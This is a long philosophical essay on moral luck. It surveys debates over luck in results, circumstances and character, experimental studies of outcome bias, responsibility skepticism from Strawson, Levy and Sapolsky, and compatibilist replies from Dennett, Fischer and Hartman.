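Moore has a further argument against the compromise. He says that "luck is luck", so if it is morally irrelevant in one place, it is irrelevant everywhere. Since nearly everyone accepts that luck matters somewhere, he concludes that it must matter in results too. Hartman defends the same conclusion but thinks this argument assumes what the other side denies, so he argues by analogy instead.

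Three assassins make the same plan to kill. Sneezy is about to shoot when an allergy sets off a sneezing fit, and she loses her chance. Off-Target shoots, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Bullseye shoots and kills. Sneezy and Off-Target differ by luck in circumstances, which can matter according to the Asymmetry View, so Hartman takes Off-Target to be more blameworthy than Sneezy because he actually tried to kill someone. But Off-Target and Bullseye are related in much the same way, since they have the same intentions, only luck separates them, and the worse event depended on a voluntary act. This is good evidence, though not proof, that Bullseye is more blameworthy than Off-Target.

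A defender of the compromise can answer that Off-Target and Bullseye did the same thing, whereas Sneezy did not. Hartman accepts this difference but asks why it should matter. He says that insisting that blame depends only on free actions repeats the compromise without defending it.

Eduardo Rivera-López offers a reason to accept moral luck in circumstances but not in results. He argues that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold anyone responsible without it. Everyone acts in circumstances they did not choose, so if luck in circumstances ruled out blame, we could not hold anyone responsible. But we can easily ignore luck in results and still blame people for what they tried to do. Hartman replies that this principle also needs defending, since it is not obvious why moral luck should exist only where our practices need it.

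Nelkin questions the other half of the analogy. Luck in circumstances may matter in some cases and not in others. Sneezy seems about as blameworthy as Off-Target, because she had the plan, the gun and the settled intention, and only a sneeze stopped her. Luck in circumstances seems to matter more for Nagel's emigrant, who never formed any murderous plan. But the emigrant and the officer are much less like Off-Target and Bullseye, so the analogy is weaker in the case where its starting point is more convincing. Anna Nyman argues that the analogy is too weak even with Hartman's original three. I think Nelkin's reply is the most damaging, because it does not depend on any theory of when moral luck is allowed.

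The compromise depends on where results begin. They might begin once a person has formed an intention, exerted her will or moved her body. If the action is the mental act of setting out to drive drunk, the woman whose car would not start did exactly what the drunk drivers did, and the dead battery was luck in results. If the action is driving, she never performed it, and the battery was luck in circumstances. The compromise therefore implies different judgments of her in the two cases, though the facts about her are the same.

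*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* draws the line differently. With luck in results, we judge the same thing that luck affects, such as a death. With luck in circumstances, we judge something else. Luck determines which of two judges is offered a bribe, but we judge how he responds to the offer. This distinction explains why people feel that the corrupt judge has only himself to blame. However, it groups luck in character with luck in results, because a lucky trait such as courage is also the thing we admire. It therefore supports a different compromise from the usual one.

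Fairness is also an awkward reason to reject luck in results but accept other kinds of luck. It seems unfair to blame the driver who killed someone more than the other driver, but it seems just as unfair to blame either of them more than the woman whose car would not start, or the one whose father died. Hartman argues that a completely fair morality would require people to have created themselves, which is impossible. He concludes that people who reject only some moral luck cannot give unfairness as their reason. They might answer that a little unfairness is better than a lot, and that we can avoid it most easily when judging results.

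Hartman also has to explain why so many people feel that the two drivers are equally blameworthy. He borrows John Greco's distinction between a person's moral record and her moral worth. Her record contains what she has done and brought about, and luck can make it worse. Her worth depends on how she acts and would act in a wide range of situations, and hitting a pedestrian doesn't change that. Hartman thinks people rightly see that neither driver is a worse person and wrongly infer that neither is more blameworthy. Like Zimmerman, he thinks the drivers differ in what they are responsible for but are equal in some deeper way. He and Zimmerman disagree about which of these comparisons determines how much blame each driver deserves.

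### What people judge when they see both outcomes

Much of this argument assumes that people ordinarily blame the unlucky more. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested this with a version of Nagel's bath example. Anna leaves her two-year-old by the tub for five minutes to answer the phone and comes back to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but comes back to find her son still standing where she left him.

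In the first experiment, each of 196 participants read about only one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna judged her action more wrong (by 0.44 standard deviations), thought her more blameworthy (0.39) and wanted more punishment for her (0.79). So the outcome had a modest effect on judgements of wrongness and blame, and a large one on punishment.

The results were different when 95 other people read both stories and rated both mothers. Of these, 89 per cent gave Anna and Beth identical ratings for wrongness and 87 per cent did so for blame, but only 64 per cent did so for punishment. Kneer and Machery repeated the test on 320 people with a story about a toymaker who fails to check his paint for lead, which kills three children in one version. Identical ratings were given by 89 per cent for wrongness, 83 per cent for blame and 55 per cent for punishment. Most people also agreed with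 the general principle that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy, whatever happens by chance.

To find out why people who see only one case react to the result, Kneer and Machery asked 566 participants what the mother knew and believed, what she should have believed, and how likely an accident was. Ratings of what she knew and believed hardly differed between the groups. But participants who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for those who read about the safe child. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have seen the danger. In the toymaker version, once the analysis allowed for these differences, the outcome had no significant further effect on judgements of wrongness or blame, though it still affected judgements of punishment.

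Kneer and Machery attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. One could defend the participants because an accident is some evidence that an accident was likely. But Anna and Beth did the same thing in the same situation, so the risk was the same, and negligence depends on the risk at the time of acting.

The results support the people who deny moral luck, though in a slightly different way than they expected. The original idea was that a bad result reveals a bad intention. These participants thought the unlucky mother had been more careless because they thought the danger had been greater. They did not attribute worse knowledge or beliefs to her.

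Later studies have mostly reached similar conclusions. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants and again found that when an outcome is harmful, people think harm was more probable and judge the person responsible more negligent and culpable. *They should have known better* describes two studies, with 343 and 341 participants, that varied a driver's negligence separately from the harm she caused. It concludes that researchers have often overestimated the effect of outcomes and underestimated that of negligence. When a story leaves out how careful someone was, readers often make their own assumption and judge her by it.

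Researchers still disagree about blame. In earlier experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, judgements of wrongness followed what a person wanted and believed, while blame and punishment depended much more on what happened. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, still describes the evidence this way. Kneer and Machery found instead that blame followed the same pattern as wrongness. Cushman suggested to them that the wording may matter, since he had asked about "blame" and they had asked who was "blameworthy". People might think it right to blame Anna more without thinking that she deserves it more, which is roughly what Wolf's account would predict.

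The studies are also limited because most participants were Americans recruited online, and because showing people two matching stories may itself encourage matching answers. Kneer and Machery suggest that people may favour harsher punishment for reasons unrelated to blame, such as deterrence. This explanation fits their findings poorly, because they asked how much punishment each mother deserved, and a large minority said that Anna deserved more even after reading about Beth.

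If the findings hold up, they weaken Moore's argument considerably. He needs greater resentment to be a response to greater blameworthiness, but some of it seems to come from misjudging the risk. The findings weaken Hartman's analogy much less, because it deliberately avoids relying on the feeling that the killer driver is worse. They also can't settle whether the results of an action matter morally, since a large majority can be wrong about morality. And they don't address luck in circumstances or character, where most of the disagreement about success lies.

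### Praise for success

In the bakers' case, Zimmerman would say that all three deserve equal praise, but that Ana has more to take credit for than Ben, whose street the city closed, and Ben has more than Carla, who never got a bank loan. On the usual compromise, Ana and Ben deserve equal praise, and Carla may deserve less because she never did the work. Someone who accepts moral luck in results can also rank Ana above Ben, because she created something good and he did not.

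The case of the coach matters most for people who succeed by taking risks. If Ana had risked her family's savings on opening in a street she knew nothing about, Enoch would give her no more credit for succeeding than for failing. Ben, who chose sensibly and failed, would deserve more credit than she would. Swenson adds that you get "less credit for doing the right thing" in easy circumstances, because people expect more of you, as he told William & Mary, his university. He means moral credit, so this would apply to Ana's honesty with her suppliers when money was plentiful, but not to the quality of her bread.

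People who accept moral luck need not think that Ana is a better person than Ben. Using Hartman's distinction, they can praise her more for the bakery while holding that its survival does not reveal any character trait that Ben lacks. So whether or not one accepts moral luck, Ana's success is not a reason to think her more admirable than Ben, unless it is evidence of something else.

It often is evidence, but people probably overrate it. The experiments compared harm with the absence of harm, so it is a guess that the same bias affects praise. If it does, someone who hears only about Ana will think her shop was always likely to do well and that she was shrewd to see it. Ben's former customers may decide he should have known better than to open on that street.

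## The view that everything comes down to luck

Nagel concluded that the control principle, applied consistently, leaves almost no genuine agency, but he could not give up seeing people as agents. Responsibility skeptics accept the conclusion. They think philosophers who argue over the two drunk drivers are looking for a boundary between luck and choice that does not exist, because luck shapes people's choices as thoroughly as it shapes outcomes.

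### The Basic Argument

The best-known case for this view comes from the British philosopher Galen Strawson. In its simplest version, which Strawson (1994) gives in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, the Basic Argument has three premises:

1. You do what you do, in any situation, because of the way you are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
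3. You cannot be ultimately responsible for the way you are in any respect.

It follows that you can't be ultimately responsible for what you do.

Strawson explains ultimate responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If people were ultimately responsible, it would at least make sense to say that a god could justly torment some of them forever and reward others with eternal bliss. People can understand this kind of responsibility without believing the story, and many atheists have thought they had it.

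The first premise is hard to deny for deliberate actions. Ana opened a bakery because she loved baking, wanted to be her own boss and thought she could bear the risk. The argument for the second premise is that if these wants and beliefs explain what she did, and she is no more responsible for them than for her height, it is hard to see how she became responsible for opening the bakery. Many critics reject this argument because they think people can be responsible for acting on reasons they never chose to have.

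The third premise seems to conflict with the fact that people improve themselves. Suppose Dora is lazy at twenty but makes herself hardworking by thirty. She sets two alarms, asks her friends to nag her and takes a job that starts at six. If people can be responsible for their own character, Dora is responsible for hers.

Strawson replies that Dora must have consciously chosen the change, not just caused it, and that she could choose only in light of what she already cared about. At twenty she was ashamed of living off her parents and stubborn enough to carry on after a bad first week. To be ultimately responsible for her industry, she must also be responsible for that shame and stubbornness, so she must have chosen them too, in light of an earlier character, and so on. The series could begin only with a choice by someone who had no character yet, and who would therefore have no basis for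 choosing. Dora's actual history goes back only as far as her genes and a childhood that other people arranged.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he denies that this can make them ultimately responsible for the result, because both the kind of change they attempt and how far they succeed depend on what they are already like. In *Luck swallows everything* (1998), an article for Times Higher Education, he considers the objection that someone who struggles to be good has earned her goodness. He answers that she is lucky to have the sort of character that leads her to make the effort.

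Someone might reply that the self is separate from its character, so that Dora's shame inclined her to reform but she still had to decide. Strawson asks why this self decides as it does. If it decides because of the way it is, the regress starts again, and if it decides for no reason, the decision is an accident.

For the same reason, the argument doesn't depend on determinism. Suppose determinism is false, and a random event in Dora's brain led her to set the first alarm. That would break the chain of causes leading back to her childhood, but she would be no more responsible for the random event than for her genes. Strawson's argument also doesn't rely on discoveries about the brain.

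Strawson reports that the Basic Argument convinces almost all of his students, while many professional philosophers dismiss it as wrong or irrelevant. Even people it convinces find it hard to live by. He imagines someone about to spend her last ten-pound note on a cake when she sees a man collecting for Oxfam. However firmly she believes the argument, it will seem to her that the choice is entirely up to her and that she will be fully responsible for it.

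*The Bounds of Freedom* accepts that, in another sense of "responsible", normal adults are responsible for what they do, whatever made them who they are. Ana's admirers may have meant only this, since they never thought she deserved heaven for her bread. Strawson therefore has to show that ordinary credit requires the ultimate kind of responsibility.

### The regression principle

Each backward step in Dora's story depends on the idea that if a person isn't responsible for the causes of something, she isn't responsible for the thing itself. The regression principle applies the same idea to luck. If the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, so is the thing itself. Together with the control account of luck, this principle implies that everything is luck. Dora, like everyone else, did not control her genes or early upbringing, so these are luck. They produced her early character,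 so that is luck too. Her early character and her circumstances produced her first choices, and those choices helped to form her later character. The same reasoning applies to each later step, including her opening a bakery and its doing well.

The principle would be far too strong if a single uncontrolled cause were enough to rule out responsibility, since Ana could not bake without oxygen and has no control over whether there is any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, Michael Istvan defends the Basic Argument by saying it needs only a weaker claim, that someone isn't responsible for an act if no factor that contributed to it was up to her. This claim is much more plausible, and it still leads to the skeptic's conclusion if every cause goes back in the end to things the person did not control.

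Even so, it is not obvious that luck in what led to an action always makes the action itself a matter of luck. Hartman imagines Jim, who tells a lie just as lightning strikes close by. A slightly different strike would have killed him, so he was lucky to be in a position to lie. Levy, himself a skeptic, replies that Jim was not therefore lucky to lie. Someone could likewise say that Ana was lucky to be patient and to live in a city with an empty shop, but not lucky to open a bakery there. A skeptic has to explain why luck in character makes what a person does a matter of luck when luck in being alive does not. Levy answers that character can determine how someone acts, whereas surviving the lightning left Jim free to tell the truth.

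### Levy's two kinds of luck

Levy's book *Hard Luck* (2011) is the fullest attempt to base skepticism about free will on luck alone. He writes that "it is not ontology that rules out free will, it is luck", meaning that luck rules it out whatever the causal structure of the universe. He asks whether it is ever fair to treat one person better or worse than another because of what they did, when the difference in treatment does no further good. He says he doesn't have heaven and hell in mind.

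Levy's argument uses luck in character and what he calls present luck, which is luck around the moment of choice. Suppose Ana hesitated for a week before signing her lease. If her character settled the matter, she signed because she is bold and patient, and she was lucky to be so. If her character left the matter open, something else decided it, such as her mood that morning or a friend's remark she happened to remember. She didn't control these things either. Levy argues that everything people do depends on one kind of luck or the other, and often both, and that each rules out responsibility.

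Many compatibilists would answer that adults gradually take responsibility for the character they began with, as Dora did. But as Levy puts it, "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". Dora's attempts to reform were themselves choices, so either her starting character or her luck at the time explains them.

Libertarians about free will have more trouble with present luck. Peter van Inwagen imagines God rewinding the world to just before a decision and letting it run again. If Ana's decision was undetermined, she signs on some replays and walks away on others, though nothing about her differs beforehand, so it is hard to see how she could deserve credit for the difference. Compatibilists have often treated this as a problem only for libertarians, but McKenna (2025) argues that they face it too, and that their usual appeal to a person's responsiveness to reasons is not enough to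 solve it. He proposes another solution that preserves moral responsibility.

Hartman objects to Levy with the case of Jane, who comes from a family of thieves, is happy to be a thief and takes a wallet that a neighbour has left within reach. Her upbringing settles what she does, but she has as much control over her hand as anyone. Levy agrees that she has control, but says that luck removes her responsibility directly. He admits that he can't explain why luck does this, except by pointing to clear cases and common intuitions. He adds that people who think responsibility requires control can't explain why it does either. This is a fair reply, but it gives readers who don't share his intuition about Jane little reason to change their minds.

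Hill argues in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?* that some important acts involve neither kind of luck. In Hill's example, Smith comes across a badly injured man, with nobody else around, and phones for an ambulance. Smith would have done so in almost any mood, so his decision owes little to present luck. It also took only ordinary empathy and moral sense. Levy does not count very common traits as luck, so on his account nobody is lucky to be cleverer than their dog. Hill thinks the same is true of having basic moral competence.

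Levy responds with a dilemma that he first applied to a similar example. If nearly everyone would have done the same, Smith deserves no praise. If it took unusual effort, the capacity for that effort is uncommon and so is a matter of luck. Hill denies the first claim, and he seems right that a decent act can deserve some praise even if most people would have done it. But his example doesn't help Ana much, because people celebrate careers for being out of the ordinary, and the traits behind them tend to be uncommon too. Levy's argument is therefore hardest to answer when it is applied to success.

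In a mostly respectful review of *Hard Luck*, Bailey suspects that Levy's standards for responsibility are still too high. Levy holds that Ana is responsible for opening a bakery only if she is responsible for opening it rather than doing something else, and that any luck in the explanation of why she did one rather than the other removes her responsibility completely. Bailey asks why she couldn't deserve something for opening the bakery even if she isn't responsible for doing that rather than something else. If luck only reduced responsibility, as many people would expect, Levy's examples would support modesty about success and not skepticism.

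### Pereboom and Caruso

Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He describes Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. Plum can usually control himself, understands moral reasons and acts on desires that he could resist, but his programming ensures that he will decide to kill White for selfish reasons. Most people hesitate to say that he deserves blame. Pereboom gives four such cases, beginning with more direct interference and ending with a Plum whose genes and surroundings determined the same decision without any neuroscientists. He challenges compatibilists to say where in the series Plum becomes responsible. Some reply that Plum is responsible in all four cases. Others look for a difference between the cases, and critics have tended to answer them by adjusting the story.

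The same test works for praise. If neuroscientists had programmed Ana to be patient and to love baking, we might admire their work more than hers. Unlike Strawson, Pereboom does not think deserved praise is impossible in principle. A person who could start new chains of causes without being caused to do so might have the right kind of control, but he thinks our best physical theories give us no reason to believe such people exist.

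Gregg Caruso puts more weight on unequal lives. In *Just Deserts*, a book-length debate with the compatibilist Daniel Dennett (Dennett and Caruso 2021), he says that if he had been born into a civil war he would probably have been capable of murder. Dennett grants this but thinks that skill and hard work can overcome bad luck. He quotes a successful gambler who said that the harder he worked, the luckier he got. Caruso replies that people need luck to develop skills and the capacity for work. Dennett answers that someone with a feckless personality might have "the luck to have an assiduous coach".

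With that answer, Dennett concedes Caruso's point, since finding the coach is also luck. He can accept this because he doesn't think responsibility requires a history free of luck. He thinks it requires the competence that most adults reach by one path or another, just as a skilled tennis player plays well however she learned. The two men largely agree about how people become skilled but disagree about whether being skilled is enough for responsibility.

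### Sapolsky's biology

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky brought skepticism to a much larger audience with his book *Determined* (2023). In an excerpt, Sapolsky (2024) traces the causes of a single act back in time. Neurons fired a second before the act, set off by something the person saw or remembered. Hormones had altered how sensitive her brain was that day, and experience had changed its connections over the previous months. Her brain had formed in the womb and developed through childhood and adolescence. Earlier causes include her genes, the culture that shaped how her mother held her, and evolution. She chose none of this, so Sapolsky concludes that people are nothing more than the biological and environmental luck that brought them to the present moment.

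Sapolsky then describes a university graduation, with families taking photographs while a man from the grounds crew empties the bins. If the man and a graduate had had each other's genes, womb and childhood, he says, they would have changed places. He adds that he will be content if readers conclude only that there is much less free will than they thought.

In his review of *Determined*, Fischer replies that the swap illustrates determinism but doesn't show that determinism rules out responsibility. Compatibilists already accept that different causes would have produced different people. They want to know whether the graduate acted for her own reasons, and Fischer finds no argument in the book that she didn't. He also doubts that the two could trade their entire pasts if a person's past is part of what makes her who she is.

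Fischer also rejects Sapolsky's argument from history. As scientists discovered the causes of epilepsy and schizophrenia, people stopped blaming those who had them, and Sapolsky expects the same to happen with all behaviour. Fischer answers that those discoveries excused people because the causes interfered with their ability to reason and control themselves, so it does not follow that every cause excuses. In *Free will beyond confusion*, Schleim (2026) makes the same point about criminal courts, where judges consider what kind of cause an act had and how far the defendant could control it, and no one needs to show that it had no cause.

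In a 2022 interview, *On free will or the lack thereof*, Sapolsky compared asking only whether someone intended an act to judging a film by its last three minutes. This is a good criticism of people who ignore the person's history, but compatibilists can consider that whole history and still think the act was the person's own doing. To rule out their view, Sapolsky needs something like Strawson's second premise, which no discovery about neurons could establish.

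His more modest aim seems easier to defend. Fischer accepts that a hard childhood can reduce the blame a person deserves and that this should make us humble. By the same reasoning, the graduate would deserve less credit, though not necessarily none.

The historian Jessica Riskin complains instead that determinists reduce people to passive objects of their fate. *Determinism is not Fatalism* discusses her review and rejects the charge. Dora's case shows why the charge fails against most skeptics. If determinism is true, she was always going to set two alarms, but she would still have overslept without them.

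### What skeptics keep

Strawson says that many institutions of reward and punishment seem indispensable in practice. Skeptics can therefore keep wages, prizes and fines that encourage useful work or discourage harm. Pereboom and Caruso would detain dangerous people to protect others, much as doctors quarantine people for infections they did not choose to catch. Pereboom would also still ask people to explain themselves and apologise, because this does good. The philosopher Bruce Waller adds that people can take charge of their own lives, and value doing so, without deserving praise or blame for how those lives go. Skeptics can also keep part of gratitude. Ana can be thankful to the aunt who taught her to bake, and glad of what she did, without thinking the aunt earned a reward.

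Skeptics give up the idea that anyone should fare better or worse simply because of what they did. In Levy's words, "there are no desert-entailing differences between moral agents". The loss is clearest when rewards and penalties have no useful effect. Fischer thinks the quarantine view implies that we should release Hitler if he sincerely repented and no longer posed any danger. Skeptics could reply that keeping him locked up would deter other would-be tyrants, but then their answer depends on that effect. Similarly, suppose that Ana is about to retire after forty years of early mornings, and an anonymous donor is deciding whether to leave money to her or to Ben. Nobody will ever hear of the gift, so it can't encourage anyone. On the skeptics' view, Ana's years of work then give the donor no reason to prefer her.

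Skepticism also changes what Ana can be proud of. She can still take pleasure in her bread, know that her skill made it good, and think her life has been worthwhile, but she can't think her work makes her more deserving than Carla, who never got a loan, or than someone who lacked the patience to start. Sapolsky himself still seems to feel ordinary pride. He told UChicago News that he was "proud as hell" at his son's graduation, where he noticed the man emptying the bins.

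The view may also have practical drawbacks. *The Big Minority View*, a 2025 article on criminal justice, cites research linking belief in free will with better job performance and wellbeing. These are associations, and people whose work is going well may simply find it easier to believe they control their lives.

### Telling the lazy from the unlucky

One objection is that skeptics cannot distinguish someone who fails through laziness from someone who fails through bad luck. Eric owns a bakery on an open street, but he stays in bed most mornings and ends the year with the same debt as Ben. If everything is luck, Eric seems no more responsible for his debt than Ben is for his.

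Skeptics can explain how Eric's case differs from Ben's. Eric would have opened his shop if he had cared more about it, but Ben could not have reopened his street by caring more. The threat of losing his business might get Eric out of bed, but it would only frighten Ben. A bank that wants its money back has good reason to lend to Ben first, and it makes sense to ask Eric to justify his behavior. Skeptics can also accept that the laziness is Eric's own and shows what he is like. They deny only that he deserves to be worse off because of it, since they think his laziness is itself bad luck.

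The distinction between luck and choice holds as long as it has practical uses. To test it, suppose Eric has reformed, he and Ben would now work equally hard, and a charity has one secret grant to give. Many people would give it to Ben because Eric brought his debt on himself. A skeptic has to say their claims are equal and the charity might as well toss a coin. The skeptic's view also removes the usual reason for compensating people for bad luck but not for bad choices.

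Anyone who feels strongly that Ben should have the grant has some evidence against skepticism. But that feeling weakens if we learn that Eric stayed in bed because he was grieving for his wife, or that he grew up with parents who beat him whenever he tried anything. Caruso would say that we would always find something like this if we knew enough about a person. Fischer would say that grief excuses Eric because it impaired his ability to get up, and that an ordinary dislike of mornings would not excuse him, even though it also has causes.

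## The view that choice counts even though no one chose their starting point

Fischer thinks that grief would excuse Eric but an ordinary dislike of mornings would not. His verdict rests on a distinction compatibilists often make. They think that responsibility requires the ability to recognize reasons and act on them, and that some causes outside a person's control, such as a brain injury, can destroy this ability while others, such as ordinary parents and teachers, help to produce it.

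Dennett adds that skeptics confuse causing with controlling. To control a car, a driver has to watch what it does and adjust the steering in response. Ana's childhood caused her to be patient, but it cannot watch or correct her now. "Your past does not control you", he tells Caruso in the opening exchange of Dennett and Caruso. If Ana's past was roughly normal, it made her someone who controls herself, which Dennett agrees was lucky for her.

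Some people want more than this and look for free choice in a part of life that causes do not reach. Researchers who study genes and behaviour divide the differences between people into a part due to genes, a part due to the home that siblings share, and a remainder. *The Compatibilist Case for Free Will and Personal Responsibility* rejects the idea that free choice lies in the remainder, because the remainder has causes too. We can distinguish people who control themselves from people acting under a compulsion without supposing that the first group's actions are uncaused.

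### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked this idea out in the most detail, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suppose that Farid leaves school at seventeen for a job in a warehouse. Fischer and Ravizza first ask what process, or "mechanism", actually led to his choice. Farid was bored, two friends had already left, and he wanted money of his own. He thought about it for some weeks, so the mechanism was ordinary deliberation.

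They look at how Farid made his choice, not at whether he could have done something else, because the two questions can have different answers. Suppose his uncle, who owns the warehouse, had secretly arranged for the school to expel him if he decided to stay. Farid could not have stayed. But the school never had to expel him, so leaving was as much his own choice as it would have been without the arrangement.

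Next they hold the mechanism fixed and change the reasons. If a hospital had offered Farid a paid traineeship on condition that he finish school, would he have seen this as a reason to stay? He has to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to other people. If he counted a grant of £1,000 as a reason to stay but not a grant of £2,000, something would be wrong with his thinking. He must also be able to act on the reasons he sees, but this requires only one possible case in which the same mechanism operates, he has a good enough reason to stay, and he stays for that reason. They set this lower standard because people often ignore good reasons out of weakness or stubbornness, and we still hold them responsible.

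Finally, the mechanism has to be Farid's own. Fischer and Ravizza, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that a "process of taking responsibility is necessary for moral responsibility", so a person's history matters. Children learn from other people's reactions that their choices change things. They come to accept that others may fairly praise and blame them, and their experience supports these beliefs. Farid went through this in the usual way. If a hypnotist had planted the whole train of thought in him last week, it would not have been his.

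On this account Farid is responsible for leaving. His classmate Grace is not, if she left because she panics at the school gate whatever anyone offers her. Neither of them chose to be bored or to panic, but Farid could weigh his boredom against other things, while no reason to go in would have overcome Grace's panic.

Alfred Mele describes a man whose fear of going outside would keep him from his daughter's wedding, although he would leave the house if it caught fire. Similarly, Grace might run through the gate if a dog were chasing her. She would then act on a reason to go in in one case, so she seems to pass the test, but most people would still excuse her. Fischer and Ravizza can say that extreme danger sets off a different mechanism, but they have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart. A better test would probably require more than one such case and let responsibility come in degrees.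 Grace would then have a little responsibility and Farid a good deal more, which also fits how most people treat teenagers.

Caruso accepts the difference between people like Farid and people like Grace, and says compatibilists have described it well. But he denies that it supports basic desert, because Farid's likes, dislikes and reasons still come from factors beyond his control. Dennett answers "So what?" He doesn't defend basic desert either. He thinks someone who breaks a promise deserves blame because people need to rely on each other, and that adults have tacitly accepted this in return for their freedom. He compares this to sport, where a footballer who commits a foul deserves the penalty, but penalties themselves are justified because the game would not survive without them. Pereboom, who wrote the foreword, thinks the two men are "substantively quite close" on the basics.

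This is a more modest claim than people often make about success. Ana deserves her takings roughly as a striker deserves a goal, under rules that people keep because those rules work.

### Hurley against the regression principle

The regression principle holds that people are responsible for something only if they are also responsible for its causes. If it were true, responding to reasons would not make anyone responsible, since nobody is responsible for the causes of their own capacities. Susan Hurley agreed with skeptics that the principle implies nobody is responsible, but she rejected the principle. She asked why we should conclude that nobody is responsible rather than that the principle is false. She thought the question had "no obvious answer", in a passage Hartman quotes in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*.

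People have faced similar choices before. When they realised that nobody has magical powers, they concluded that there are no witches. When they realised that whales are not fish, they still believed in whales and gave up only the belief that they were fish. On Hurley's view, responsibility is more like the whale case. What makes something the kind of thing it is should explain something about it, as the chemistry of water explains why it freezes. The ability to respond to reasons explains fairly well why we hold Farid responsible and excuse Grace, but a condition that nobody could possibly meet does not.

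This argument works best against people who think responsibility is impossible. As Bailey notes, Levy usually claims only that nobody is in fact responsible, so he can say responsibility is a sensible idea that happens not to apply to us.

Anyone who rejects the regression principle also has to explain why some histories do excuse people. Hurley proposed that someone is responsible only if the process that gave her her capacities made her reasonably, though not necessarily perfectly, sensitive to the reasons that actually exist. An example from Susan Wolf, retold by Hartman, shows the appeal of this condition. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up admiring his father and, as an adult, sends people to torture chambers on a whim. He may reason consistently from his values, but his upbringing has left him insensitive to the reasons against torture. Similarly, a pupil whose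 parents taught her that book learning is sinful might leave school after careful thought and still fail Hurley's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether her proposal, or Fischer and Ravizza's, gets all the difficult cases right.

### Hartman's reply to Strawson

Hartman argues against the second premise of the Basic Argument, that people are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for the way they are. Strawson's main support for this premise is that it is part of common sense. Hartman replies that the opposite idea is part of common sense too. We admire a man who stops to help a beggar, and we still admire him after learning that his parents brought him up to do it, although someone with a worse upbringing would have walked past. So common sense supports both sides equally, and Strawson needs another reason for the premise.

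Hartman then argues that calling it a draw concedes too much to Strawson. People can't usually choose their desires, and Dora could not meet Strawson's requirement even if she lived for ever. Strawson says that not even God could meet it. Hartman doubts that people who give Dora credit for reforming have ever had such a requirement in mind. If they have not, either the requirement is false or it applies to a kind of responsibility that nobody believed in.

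Strawson reports that almost all his students find the argument convincing, which is evidence against Hartman because it suggests that they find the requirement at least somewhat intuitive. Hartman's explanation is that people generalise too fast from unchosen conditions such as severe trauma, indoctrination and mental illness, which plainly reduce responsibility by damaging self-control. But unchosen character also includes the basic ability to understand and act on moral reasons. That ability makes responsibility possible, and nobody could freely choose to acquire it, since choosing freely already requires it. Most unchosen traits, such as a taste for green curry, make no difference to responsibility.

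Hartman describes responsibility as growing gradually, in place of Strawson's regress. When a child first acquires enough self-control, she becomes responsible for some of her actions to a tiny degree, even though she isn't responsible for having that self-control. Those actions help to form her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for her character, and then slightly more responsible for what she does next. By twenty, Dora had some responsibility for her shame and stubbornness, as well as her laziness.

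Hartman concedes that his diagnosis doesn't prove Strawson wrong, since an unchosen ability could be necessary for responsibility and still rule it out. The disagreement is then about whether responsibility can develop from things for which nobody is responsible. The idea is not absurd, since a child becomes an adult without having been one before, and many other things begin in the same way. But the responsibility that develops may be only the practical kind that skeptics already accept, in which Dora takes charge of her life without deserving anything for it.

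### Whether luck evens out

Someone could accept all this and still think it unfair to hold people to the same standard when some had a much better start. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett answered that luck tends to average out in the long run. He imagined a race in which runners start slightly ahead or behind according to their month of birth. The head start would be unfair in a hundred-yard dash but would hardly matter in a marathon, because so much else affects the result.

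Bruce Waller called it absurd to think that luck averages out, because good starts lead to further advantages and bad ones to further trouble. Dennett replied in 2012, in *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"*, with an imaginary population of 300 million in which early luck led to more of the same for only 3 million. Waller could collect many sad cases, but for the other 99 per cent, a deprived childhood would be as likely to turn out well as badly, and so would a privileged one. Dennett also thinks that society works to even out early luck. Schools and youth programmes help children who are going wrong, and parents who know that others will blame their grown-up children have a reason to bring them up well. But Dennett gives no real figures, so his example shows only that luck could average out.

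In an exchange with Dennett in the magazine *Aeon*, part of which Ethical Psychology (2018) reposted, Caruso says that luck "does not average out in the long run". Tom Clark objects to the comparison with sport in *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (Clark, Dennett and Waller), because every team starts a new season with no points, but in life nothing resets, so advantages accumulate. Levy's argument suggests one reason they accumulate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the choices by which people later reshape themselves largely express the character they began with. Someone who starts with little patience or confidence is therefore less likely to make good use of a second chance.

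The two sides disagree about whether a good start improves a person's later luck, which is an empirical question. A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose two children begin ten points apart, and every year a fair coin for each child moves that child ten points up or down. After thirty years, the child who began ahead is still ahead in only about 55 per cent of cases, much as in Dennett's marathon. Now suppose the better start also makes good years more likely, so that the first child has a 60 per cent chance of one each year and the second has 40 per cent. The first child is then ahead after thirty years about 95 per cent of the time, even though the initial gap is the same.

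In the first version, later luck outweighs a head start, but that does not make the result fair. The children usually end up much further apart than they began, and coins produced the whole difference. A marathon is fair because the best runner usually wins, so Dennett needs skill and effort to decide a great deal. He believes that they do, but he still has to answer Caruso's objection that skill is itself a matter of luck, and he can't do that by appealing to averages.

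### Choices that nothing determined

Libertarians about free will also think that choice counts despite unchosen beginnings, but they think compatibilists set too low a standard for free choice. They argue that if the past and the laws of nature had fixed Farid's decision before he was born, it would hardly be free just because the causes passed through his deliberation.

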